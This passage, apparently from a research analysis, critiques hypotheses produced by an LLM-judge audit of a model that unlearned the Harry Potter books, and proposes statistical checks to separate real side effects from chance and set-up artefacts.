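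The hypothesis had an AUC of 0.572 in its own context and 0.519 elsewhere. The subjects it lists should not help the judge on new responses, so either another clause helped, perhaps the one about gossip, or the hypothesis passed by chance. It looks the most likely of the paper's examples to be a false finding.

The hypothesis about religious denominations had the highest AUC of all, but one of its examples is doubtful. GPT-5 lists as an error that the unlearned model described DiNardo as a "cardinal" instead of an archbishop. Daniel DiNardo, the former archbishop of Galveston–Houston, has been a cardinal since 2007. A high AUC therefore does not guarantee that every example is right.

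Pope and colleagues also tested a shorter version of this hypothesis that kept the contrast between concrete facts and incomplete or generic responses but dropped the examples. The AUC fell from 0.644 to 0.570. Shortening the hypothesis about careers lowered its AUC from 0.604 to 0.570. The general contrast seems to explain part of the judge's success, and the rest came from the details or chance.

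Anthropic's CHIVE pipeline finds unexpected behaviours and applies a stricter check to explanations of them. It edits the prompt and tests whether the behaviour changes as the explanation predicts. For example, if misleading parameter names cause a model's coding error, renaming the parameters should prevent the error.

The same approach could test the hypotheses about unlearning. If the unlearned model leaves blanks because it cannot produce specific facts, adding those facts to the prompt should remove most of the extra blanks. If the blanks remain, lost knowledge is probably the wrong explanation, even though the observation about blanks is correct. Researchers could also split each hypothesis into clauses and compute a separate AUC for each on new responses.

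### Checks that would decide

The three readings predict different results for five fairly cheap checks.

| Check | Real side effect | Chance | Artefact |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Compare the parent model with itself | Findings in at most 5% of runs | Findings in at most 5% of runs | Findings in many runs, if the fault is in the set-up |
| Shuffle the model labels and repeat the analysis | Findings in at most 5% of runs | Findings in at most 5% of runs | Findings in many runs, if the fault is in the analysis |
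| Test the same ten hypotheses on new prompts | Mean AUC somewhat below 0.588 but clearly above 0.5 | Mean AUC of about 0.5 | Mean AUC above 0.5 only if the fault recurs |
| Count blank and unfinished responses | More in the unlearned model | About equal | About equal, unless the fault changed the responses |
| Compare versions with more or less unlearning | Difference grows with training | No difference at any stage | Difference already present with little or no training |

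Comparing the parent model with itself is the best test for an artefact. *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026) shows why this baseline matters. It compares different models' scores for presidential actions, and also compares two runs of one model on the same day. Different models mostly differed by 0.67 to 0.88 points. Two settings of Claude Opus differed by 0.38 points, about as much as two runs of the same setting, so this difference is not evidence that the setting had an effect.

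For the unlearning comparison, Pope and colleagues would use the parent model in both roles and keep everything else the same, including the random choice of prompts. A BOLD run would cost about $4.65, not counting computing time. A fault that produces seven or more findings every time would probably show up in the first run. Confirming that the method meets its 5% limit would take more runs. If 60 runs, costing about $280, produced no findings, the true rate would probably be below 5%.

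Shuffling the labels needs no new responses, but it would test only the analysis and not how the researchers collected the responses.

Researchers could settle whether the ten hypotheses passed by chance by testing them, with their wording unchanged, on both models' responses to new prompts. More prompts are easy to make because BOLD's are the first six to nine words of Wikipedia sentences. With 400 judgments per hypothesis, the mean of the ten AUCs would have a standard error of about 0.009, so even a true mean of 0.55 would be more than five standard errors above chance. However, a set-up fault could recur on the new prompts, so this check does not replace comparing the parent with itself.

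A direct count avoids the need for a judge. When one of their methods indicated that a version of Qwen 2.5 7B fine-tuned on risky financial advice gave much shorter responses, Kempf and colleagues measured the lengths. The responses averaged 68 tokens, against 496 for the original model. For the unlearned model, a short program could count underscores, lists of options and requests for the user to fill something in. Researchers would have to exclude responses cut off at the 112-token limit, or they would count long responses as unfinished.

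If 5% of the parent's responses contained a blank, and each model had 23,679 responses, the standard error of the difference between the two models' rates would be about 0.2 percentage points. Even a rise from 5% to 6% would be clear. Vagueness is harder to count, but researchers could reasonably start with the number of dates and figures per response. To check for factual errors, they could compare a sample of responses with the original Wikipedia sentences.

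Comparing versions of the model with different amounts of unlearning would give the most direct evidence about the cause. Eldan and Russinovich report results for every 20 steps of training, and Microsoft says all 120 steps took half an hour on four A100 processors, so repeating the training would take little compute. A researcher could save the model every 20 steps and compare each version with the parent, using the same prompts and a fixed set of hypotheses.

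The timing of the change could also help explain it. The model's familiarity with the books, measured by its completions, stopped falling at step 80, but the probability that it would continue "Harry Potter studies" with the generic word "the" rose from 28% to 57% over the next 40 steps. If the differences on BOLD come from a growing preference for generic words, they should keep increasing over those last 40 steps, whereas they should level off if they come from the forgetting itself.

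Eldan and Russinovich also trained a version without the reinforced model, using only the substitute names. It matched the released model's familiarity score but did worse on the benchmarks, scoring 0.54 against 0.56 on HellaSwag and 0.70 against 0.73 on ARC-Easy. Comparing this version with the parent would test whether the BOLD findings depend on the amount of forgetting or of general damage. If general damage causes them, this version should produce more findings than the released model, even though both have forgotten the books to the same extent.
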